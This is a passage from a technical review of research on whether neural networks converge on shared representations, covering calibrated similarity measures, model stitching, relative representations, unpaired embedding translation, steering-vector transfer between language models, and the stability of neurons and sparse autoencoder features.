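A score of 0.51 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.21/0.70 = 0.30, and a perfect score stays at 1. If the representations are unrelated, the true pairing is no different from a random one, so the calibrated score is positive at most 5% of the time. But a calibrated score of zero doesn't prove that two representations are unrelated. The four-point pair would get a calibrated CKA of zero, even though an invertible linear map turns one into the other.

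They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures as Huh and colleagues had done. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

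Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks are converging on the same local neighbourhoods (which inputs are near which), and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It does not cover how far away the neighbours are, because a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They see their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

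The calibrated correlation for CKA is 0.45, so the trend is weaker but remains. The method also assumes that, if the models are unrelated, every reassignment of captions is equally likely. This assumption fails for grouped data, such as several frames from one video, unless the reassignments preserve the group structure.

### Shared relations and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once. mKNN is local and measures only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and uses the sizes of distances or inner products. Either difference could explain why only one of the two trends survived calibration.

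To separate them, You and colleagues added spanning-tree overlap, which covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances. They also made versions of both overlap measures that take distances into account. Each shared neighbour or shared tree line gets the weight

exp(−|log r| / τ),

where r is the ratio of its lengths in the two models, after putting both models on a common scale. A smaller tolerance τ requires the lengths to match more closely. The table gives the calibrated overlap that remained, as a share of the overlap without weights, averaged over 204 model pairs.

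| Tolerance τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this decline is inevitable, because a smaller τ lowers the weight of every mismatch. The increase in agreement with model size also flattened for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. Without weights, both measures were above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that relations between inputs converge locally and globally, and that distances converge much less. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

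The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of shared tree lines join an input to its nearest neighbour, so it is unsurprising that tree overlap and mKNN had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the model pairs. In at least 93% of pairs, the models shared more of the other lines than expected by chance, so they agree on something beyond nearest neighbours. However, Shi and colleagues could not establish that this further agreement grows with model size.

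### Neighbours among millions of captions

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections, comparing the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours counted | Overlap among 1,024 items | Overlap among 15 million items |
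|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

With more candidates, each model finds closer neighbours, but the vision model's neighbours differ from the language model's. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. Pairs of models with the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so mKNN can still detect fine-grained agreement where it exists.

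When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of a million items, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared with ten neighbours but reappeared with the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the items within them differently. On this view, the neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local are also coarse, because ten of 1,024 items is about 1%.

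Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about scale. On sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs, scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4% when k was the same fraction of the set. They attribute the collapse at least partly to using a fixed k, since a photograph's k nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set. That is a reason to report k/n, but the collapse still shows that the representations differ, because identical representations would agree at every scale, as Koepke and colleagues note.

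The overlap also declines at different rates for different kinds of model pair. With k fixed at 10, the median slopes that Shi and colleagues measured imply that making the set 64 times larger reduces the overlap by about 4% for language models that differ only in seed, 58% for pairs of vision models and 91% for vision–language pairs.

Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which could explain the gap between modalities. Koepke and colleagues tested this with descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Longer descriptions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, RSA between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of its value between vision models, while CKA reached 83–92%. CKA depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance, where the modalities agree best.

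Koepke and colleagues also checked whether recent language models continued the original trend. When they ranked models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, those stronger than the ones in the 2024 study did not agree more with DINOv2. The trend partly continued when they ranked models by the older language-modelling benchmarks.

### A trend that calibration reverses

The CKA trend may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated. Shi and colleagues repeated the procedure with four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

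| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large one has a maximum of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. The raw score rises with model size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.17. The threshold closely tracks the highest chance score among the layer pairs, which comes from the pair with the most effective dimensions. The highest real score can come from other layers, so a single high-dimensional layer can lower the calibrated score of the whole model.

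This can't happen if the layers are fixed in advance at the middle or end of each network. With the layers fixed, the trend of calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their evidence is also limited because they had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend within those families to be statistically significant.

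Clipping extreme activations before comparing representations, as Huh and colleagues do, can also reverse a trend. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues found size trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. The mKNN trend therefore persists after calibration but can depend on clipping. Clipping also acts on each unit separately, so mKNN with clipping is not strictly invariant to rotation.

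### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of the dispute is about how similar two representations must be to count as converging. Gröger et al. and Koepke et al. agree that mKNN is above chance on 1,024 items but differ over whether agreement at that scale is enough, which more experiments won't settle. Papers that claim convergence should state the measure, the fraction of inputs counted as neighbours and the tolerance for distances, because each can change the result.

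Other disagreements are factual. One is whether distances across the whole set of inputs become more alike as models grow. Researchers could test this by fixing the layers and preprocessing in advance and using more model sizes per family. Another is whether the trend has stopped in recent language models. Koepke and colleagues found that it levelled off against every size of DINOv2, but they did not improve the vision and language models together.

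### What untrained networks have in common

Random re-pairing shows how much similarity arises when inputs don't correspond, but not how much of the remaining similarity comes from training, because two untrained networks also respond to the same inputs and may have similar architectures.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, before and after training. The models were more similar to one another before training, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612 after. These scores are not corrected for chance, which may have raised both averages because many layers have more units than there were problems. But the overlap of the five nearest neighbours was also higher before training (0.592 compared with 0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01. One likely reason is that random layers tend to keep similar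 inputs close together, so untrained networks all preserve similarities already present in the text.

Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models' representations less similar, but the result for trained models depends heavily on the layer. In layers before the point where a linear classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, the average CKA was 0.875, slightly higher than for untrained models. In later layers it was 0.274.

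*The Platonic Defense* (2026) found the opposite, with trained models reaching 30 to 100 times the alignment of their untrained counterparts. The results may differ because the studies used different models and measures. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) found that the neighbour overlap between untrained networks predicted the overlap after training, with a correlation of 0.69 for vision models and 0.91 for language models. Architecture therefore seems to influence which trained models will agree.

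Even so, trained models need not share the same structure as untrained ones. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down each of 162 vision models' similarities between pictures into 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. Untrained networks scored near the bottom of this measure, as did random noise and raw pixels. Researchers therefore need to compare trained networks with untrained ones, not just untrained networks with each other, to find out whether architecture alone explains the agreement between trained models.

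### Shared statistics, hard tasks and linear structure

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument that shared data can produce shared representations. They imagine a world of separate events, in which each modality records every event with its own distinct symbol. Under suitable conditions, a contrastive learner with an objective like InfoNCE gives events a and b an inner product that is, up to a constant,

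log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Two events that occur together four times as often as they would by chance get a value of log 4, about 1.39. Changing the symbols doesn't change the probabilities, so learners trained on pictures end up with the same distances as learners trained on words.

The argument requires a one-to-one match between modalities, but Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and texts contain different information. It also requires suitable objectives, because Shi and colleagues' theorem shows that two contrastive losses can lead to different learned distances on the same data. The bound in *To Align or Not To Align* is more general: if two objectives put 30% of their neighbour probability on different inputs, even perfect training can't raise the overlap above about 70%. Even in the ideal case, the learners share a statistical model of the data. *The Concept of Representation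 in ML* (2026) distinguishes this from recovering the structure of reality.

Networks may also agree on hard tasks because those tasks have few solutions. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of this for minimal networks, which have no more units than the task requires. If a linear map relates two such networks at the last layer, then under further conditions linear maps relate them at all earlier layers. Large trained networks are usually far from minimal, so the theorem may not apply to them.

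The experimental results are mixed. Usama and Chang found that trained models were more similar on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). In mathematics, they were less similar on failed problems (0.76) than on solved ones (0.89), perhaps because few methods give the right answer. Similarity on failed problems doesn't refute the theory, which concerns networks that solve their task, but something else must explain it. Huh and colleagues found more agreement among more capable models, but Mahner and colleagues later found that neither a vision model's size nor its performance explained how widely its dimensions recurred in other models.

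Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why neighbours can agree when distances don't. They model the representation of an object as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise.

Z lists which attributes the object has, such as "animal" or "furry", and is the same for every model. M gives a particular model's weight for each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each column of A is the direction for one attribute. If these directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the inner product of two objects' representations depends mainly on the attributes they share. A cat and a dog share many attributes, so they are neighbours in every model, but the distance between them depends on each model's weights.

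To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The rewritten representations often agreed better between vision and language models than the originals did. Agreement between language models and text-embedding models was higher for more common words. The error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if it came from having too few examples.

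Bangachev and colleagues also explain the effect of width differently from Gröger and colleagues. In their account, a wider layer has room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular, so attributes interfere less with each other and agreement really improves. Shuffling the captions would remove this gain, so some increase in agreement with width should remain after calibration. The results of Shi and colleagues at fixed layers are compatible with this, but width, depth and overall size increase together in the model families they tested.

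The linear model assumes that every network uses the same attributes. It doesn't explain why separately trained networks would learn the same ones, so it has to be combined with one of the other explanations, shared data or demanding tasks.

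## Translating representations from one network to another

A more direct way to compare two representations is to use one in place of the other. Researchers pass network A's activations at some layer through a simple map, feed the result to the remaining layers of network B, and measure how well B performs its task. If B does as well as it does on its own activations, A's representation can replace B's for that task and under that kind of map. If the replacement also works from B to A, the two representations are functionally interchangeable.

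One representation can replace another without the two having a high similarity score. Suppose B is the earlier four-point network, whose next layer adds the two activations to give 0, 2, 1 and 3. With the stretched representation, the same layer gives 0, 2, 4 and 6. Rotating the stretched points anticlockwise by 31 degrees and shrinking them to 73% restores all four outputs, although the two representations' CKA is only 0.47. The next layer uses a single weighted sum, so the map has to reproduce only that sum. If the layer used both activations separately, the map would have to divide the second coordinate by 4.

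A high similarity score also does not guarantee that one network's representations can replace another's. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, deleting directions that a sentiment classifier needed barely changed the CKA score. However, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows theoretically that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the error after such a replacement.

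The meaning of a successful replacement depends on which maps are allowed, just as an invariant depends on which changes are allowed. If a rotation of the whole representation works, the distances agree, but if a very flexible nonlinear map works, that may show only that different inputs have different representations.

Almudévar and Ortega therefore define functional similarity relative to a set of permitted maps. They divide the combined network's accuracy by B's own accuracy, repeat the test from B to A, and keep the lower ratio. They test both directions because a layer's input can replace its output, with the layer itself as the map, but the output may lack information needed to replace the input. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, the two directions often gave different results. Pairs with a representational similarity near 1 were almost always interchangeable,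 but many pairs with low similarity were interchangeable too, because a task doesn't use everything that a representation encodes.

### Model stitching

The usual test of interchangeability is model stitching, which has four steps:

1. Train networks A and B, then freeze their weights.
2. Keep A's layers up to some point and B's layers after that point.
3. Join them with a new layer, the stitch, and train only this layer on the task.
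4. Compare the accuracy of the combined network with B's own.

The stitch is usually linear. In image networks it is often a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revisited it in 2021. According to Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, both studies found that linear maps are often sufficient. Bansal and colleagues argued that networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch, and proposed the "Anna Karenina" hypothesis that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Hernandez and colleagues then reported in *Model Stitching* (2022) the puzzling result that small image networks could reach high accuracy even when the stitch joined a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another.

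In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested whether stitching can detect that two networks use different information. They made pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, so either colour or shape was enough to identify the class. They trained one network on digits with random backgrounds, so it had to use shape, and another to name the background colour behind random digits. When they stitched the first half of the colour network to the second half of the shape network, the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone.

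The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured squares and stitched it to a classifier of grey digits, using only coloured squares to train and test the stitch. The digit classifier's own accuracy was 99.0%, and the stitched network reached 100% at every layer. They also replaced the first network with ten clusters of random vectors, one per class, and these stitched just as well.

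This probably works because the classes form separate clusters. Given enough dimensions, a linear map can send the cluster for red to the region that B's later layers classify as a 0, the cluster for green to the region they classify as a 1, and so on. The stitch learns this correspondence from its training labels. Smith and colleagues also cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a stitch trained to make the network label every 7 as an 8 and every 8 as a 9. This worked too, particularly at later layers.

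On harder tasks, success depended on where the networks were joined. The stylised version of ImageNet has misleading textures, so a classifier has to rely on shape.

| First half | Second half | Second network alone | Stitched at the earliest point | Stitched at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | ImageNet classifier | 76.1% | 4.8% | 100% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | Birdsong classifier | 78.0% | 15.4% | 88.4% |
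| Stylised ImageNet classifier | ImageNet classifier | 76.1% | 10.6% | 49.2% |

A failed stitch is hard to interpret, because a suitable map may exist that training didn't find. The experiments with coloured squares, noise and birdsong depart from Bansal and colleagues' protocol, because they train the stitch on a task that the second network never learned. They show that stitching accuracy alone can't establish that two networks use the same information, but not that networks which stitch well usually use different information.

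According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, the problem arises because ordinary stitching doesn't account for which input changes each network is insensitive to. One of the paper's remedies is to train the stitch to reproduce B's internal activations from the join up to the last hidden layer, as well as its answers, which leaves much less room for reassigning clusters.

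### Relative representations

Stitching needs a new trained layer for every pair of networks. Moschella and colleagues avoided this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. If a₁, …, a_K are a network's vectors for the anchors, the relative representation of an input with vector x is

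r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_K)].

Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the vectors doesn't change these cosines. If B's later layers are trained on relative representations, they can therefore take A's relative representations as input without a stitching layer. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes such combinations across seeds, architectures and languages. For two languages, the anchors are translations of the same texts.

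The method fails if one network stretches its space relative to the other. In the centred four-point pair, with a and d as anchors, b has cosines of −0.6 with a and 0.6 with d in the first representation. In the stretched representation, c has exactly these cosines, so B would mistake c for b. Moschella and colleagues note that other similarity functions give other invariances. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) uses whitening, which would remove the stretch in this example.

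### Translation without paired examples

Anchors are paired data, since the same inputs must go through both networks. Finding a translation without pairs is stronger evidence of shared structure. When the experimenter supplies the correspondence, a linear map can fit even a meaningless one if there are too few pairs, as with CCA on wide layers. Testing on new pairs guards against this, but the map was still fitted using a known correspondence. A method without pairs has only two clouds of points from different inputs and must use their shapes to work out which regions correspond, so it would do no better than chance if the shapes had nothing in common.

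Failure to translate without paired examples is less informative than failure with them, because it can happen even when two networks have identical representations. Reflecting the four-point rectangle from left to right swaps a with b and c with d but leaves the set of points unchanged, so nobody could tell from the shape alone which match is right.

Researchers first translated representations without paired examples by working with single words. A rotation found this way can relate word vectors from two languages well enough to translate words, as *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) recounts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same for text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. Their "strong" Platonic hypothesis is that networks with the same objective and modality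 converge closely enough that one can learn to translate between them without pairs.

The vec2vec method uses small networks to map each model's vectors into a common space, and from there into either model's own space. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make the two indistinguishable. This alone could match the overall distribution of vectors while mapping individual vectors wrongly, for example by putting the vector for cats where the one for lorries belongs. The objective therefore also requires that translating a vector and then translating it back recover the original, and that inner products among translated vectors be consistent with those in the target space. For one pair of models, removing either requirement reduced correct matches from 91% to zero.

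Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages each. They tested it by translating the vector of a new passage and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidate vectors in the target space belonged to the same passage. In 6 of the 20 directions between five models, both models had the same base network, BERT, and at least 99% of matches were correct without translation. The table covers only pairs of models with different base networks, for which untranslated vectors matched at chance level. CLIP is trained on both images and text.

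| Test | Candidates | Correct matches, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Passages like those in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Passages, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The paper also reports cosines of up to 0.92 between translated vectors and their targets, but these are weaker evidence because a method can have a high cosine even when its matches are mostly wrong. When translating from the Granite model to GTE, vec2vec had an average cosine of 0.87 and 95% correct matches, while a baseline method had a cosine of 0.85 and almost no correct matches.

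Translating medical-record vectors between GTE and E5, two models based on BERT, reduced correct matches from 98% to 54%, which contradicts Jha and colleagues' conclusion that the translations don't depend on the domain. Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs for a pair of models with different base networks reached 80% accuracy within a fixed budget, and the main results come from the best of several runs. Someone with no paired vectors would need another way to recognise a good run.

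Dar repeated the main experiment with a simpler method. It groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the two sets of clusters by comparing the cosines between their centres. The matched centres then serve as anchors for relative representations, which the method uses to pair passages that are likely to be similar across the two models. It fits a rotation to these approximate pairs, then improves it by repeatedly finding new neighbours and refitting. The final map is an average of rotations, so it is linear and close to a rotation.

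This method found 96% to 100% of matches in all 20 directions. It took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and about 52,000 training passages, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor and two million passages. One pair of models sometimes reached only about 90%, and Dar used 30 clusters for that pair. The method's success is better evidence of shared geometry than vec2vec's, because it uses a near-rotation, while vec2vec's nonlinear networks could bend one space to fit the other. But the average cosine between translated vectors and their targets was only 0.49 to 0.71 after centring. A translated vector can be nearer to the right target than to thousands of others without being very close to it, so this result is compatible with the finding that neighbours agree better than distances. Dar used the same five models and the same source of text, so the study didn't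 test whether the result extends to other domains.

Outside text, *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that rotations found without paired examples can translate between representations learned from different people's brain data, though it tested only the visual domain. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* studies networks that learn to predict the representation of one view of an input from another view. The best solutions for two modalities differ only by a rotation, so a rotation should suffice to translate between them, if the modalities show the same world, the paired views in each relate the same states of that world, and training whitens the representations. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) builds on this theorem but still uses ten pairs to fit a linear map.

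### Moving directions between language models

A map between two language models can also translate a single direction from one model to the other, such as a steering vector. A steering vector is often the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without some property. Adding it to the activations makes the model's output more likely to have that property.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) relates the representations of models that share training data and split text into the same word pieces. They used such maps to steer larger models with vectors from smaller ones. For example, a vector from a 2-billion-weight Gemma model made the 9-billion-weight version write about dogs. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its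 maps using only the models' output vectors for words, and steered an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-weight versions. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reuses one model's classifier on another model's final representations. Linear identifiability gives a reason to expect linear maps at the last hidden layer, but not at the middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

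Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured how much such a map loses. They trained affine stitches between models of the same family to match activations. The training didn't use the correct next word, so the stitches couldn't exploit labels as they could in the digit experiments. The table gives the error in predicting the next word piece.

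| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million weights | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion weights | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every combination did worse than the smaller model alone, though GPT-2 small into medium came very close. The models therefore share much linear structure, but an affine map doesn't make them fully interchangeable. Chen and colleagues also transferred vectors that make Gemma respond in another language. These worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Using sparse autoencoders transferred from the smaller Pythia model as a starting point reduced the computation needed to train new ones on the larger model by 30% to 50% at high accuracy.

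Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compared models from different families using 300 prompts as anchors. For each of ten properties, such as toxicity or whether a request is harmful, they described a model's direction for that property by its cosines with the model's centred anchor vectors. They averaged each anchor's cosine across several models. They then built the direction in a new model by summing that model's own anchor vectors, weighted by the averages, so they needed no examples of the property from the new model.

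The directions were similar across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, with an average cosine of 0.79, but their average cosine with Gemma was only 0.19. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families, which probably raised these figures. Among the first four families, a classifier trained on the other models was 83% accurate at identifying which of the ten properties a prompt represented, compared with 10% for guessing. For Gemma, it recognised 87% of harmful requests but almost none of the mathematical or toxic prompts. Adding a transferred direction raised a model's refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points.

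Some of the shared directions may reflect the choice of examples. The toxic examples were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news articles, so the direction could partly encode the difference between comments and news. In the first four families, the test separated these two sets with a perfect score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.77 for anger against joy, where both sets came from one collection. Differences in source can't explain all the agreement, because harmful and harmless requests also came from one collection and scored 0.95.

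## Whether individual neurons and features recur

A map between two networks can carry over a whole representation, or a direction an analyst has picked out, without showing that the networks share any parts. But explanations of networks are mostly about parts, such as a neuron that responds to commas or a direction that represents legal citations. If the network were retrained, the whole space might look much the same even though that neuron or direction was gone.

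### Neurons

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained several networks and tried to match their neurons. One method paired neurons one to one, another predicted each neuron from a few neurons in the other network, and a third matched groups with groups. The last two can find a small subspace that two networks share even if no single neuron has a counterpart. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), the networks in the 2015 study learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same axes within them.

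Gurnee and colleagues tested five GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they computed its correlation with every neuron in a second model over 100 million tokens and kept the highest value. They then repeated the search with random mixtures of the second model's neurons and subtracted the highest correlation they found from the first value. They counted a neuron as universal if this difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this criterion, and in the small model 4.2% did. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. They expect even fewer neurons to meet this criterion across models with different architectures or training data, because they regard a new seed as the smallest possible change.

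The universal neurons fire rarely but strongly, and most are easy to interpret. Some respond to words that begin with a particular letter, and one is active in medical texts. Another makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training. They appeared early, and more than 80% were still universal at the next checkpoint. Disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

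The other neurons may fail the test because individual neurons are the wrong thing to compare. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a layer can encode more properties than it has neurons if each property has its own direction across many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find those directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a layer's representation h and computes

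z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z usually has many times more entries than h, but almost all of z's entries are zero for any given input. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The reconstruction ĥ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training makes ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping z sparse. A ReLU SAE encourages sparsity by penalizing the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

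The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, like the order of units in a layer, so an analyst who trains two SAEs has to search for matching features. When both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same network, their feature directions share a coordinate system, so the analyst can compare them by cosine similarity. Most researchers count a cosine of 0.7 or more, an angle of up to about 46 degrees, as a match. This threshold is well above chance, since Jedryszek and Crook (2026) note in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only 0.035.

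The number of features that count as recurring also depends heavily on the rest of the matching rule. Some researchers accept any feature above the threshold, while others pair the features one to one. The strictest also compare the rows of W_enc, which determine when each feature becomes active. In one set of SAEs that Jedryszek and Crook trained on handwritten digits, 48% of features had a close match by W_dec alone, but only 1.7% had the same close match by both W_dec and W_enc.

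### The case for instability

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that only the SAEs' starting weights differed. They matched features using the strict rule with one-to-one pairing. Two runs shared 30% of their features for SAEs with 131,072 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

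Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description of it predicted well where it would be active, yet its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space rather than a list of the features the network "truly" uses.

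The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features reduced the smaller SAE's error, which means they captured information it had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and no feature in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity with it much above 0.3. Other features increased the error because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had.

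Larger dictionaries also tend to combine features. Suppose the inputs are three kinds of shape in three colours. A dictionary of six features is enough to describe them, and a blue square activates two, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give every combination its own feature, so a blue square activates only one. Training for sparsity favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no new information.

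Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. The breakdown is only partial, since the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. But it is hard to call "Einstein" a basic unit of the network if an SAE of another size would have represented it as a combination of other features.

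Keeping only the features that make sense to a human reader does not isolate what a model learned in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge where the feature was active. For the largest Pythia model, these judgments scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. Even an untrained network preserves structure in the text, which an SAE can pick up. The features still differed, however. With random weights, most were tied to one or a few word pieces, whereas in the trained model they became less tied to particular words in later layers.

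### One plane, two dictionaries

Two SAEs can have no features in common and still represent the same activity. Suppose part of a layer's activity is spread over a plane, with no direction more common than another. One SAE covers the plane with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the other uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Because feature activations can't be negative, covering the plane takes at least three directions, and each point needs at most two of them at once. Both SAEs reconstruct the activity in the plane perfectly. But every direction in one is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so no features count as shared under the usual rule.

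In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the instability in real SAEs is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Just over half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about a tenth in no more than 5%. These rates are far higher than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions in W_dec.

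Stable features, the ones that recurred, also contributed more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They are active more than twice as often as unstable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable ones still did much more damage to both. Descriptions of unstable features were more often about fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. On a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although the descriptions of features could still score well. Recurrence can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one in a case where interpretability scores can't.

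Gerasimov and colleagues then found that the subspace spanned by one run's unstable features fits another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own subspace does. A simulation with 100 known features, 20 of them in a single plane, reproduced the pattern. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

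The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the simulation, because the unstable features' subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable features. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would capture about 60% of each other's variance by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

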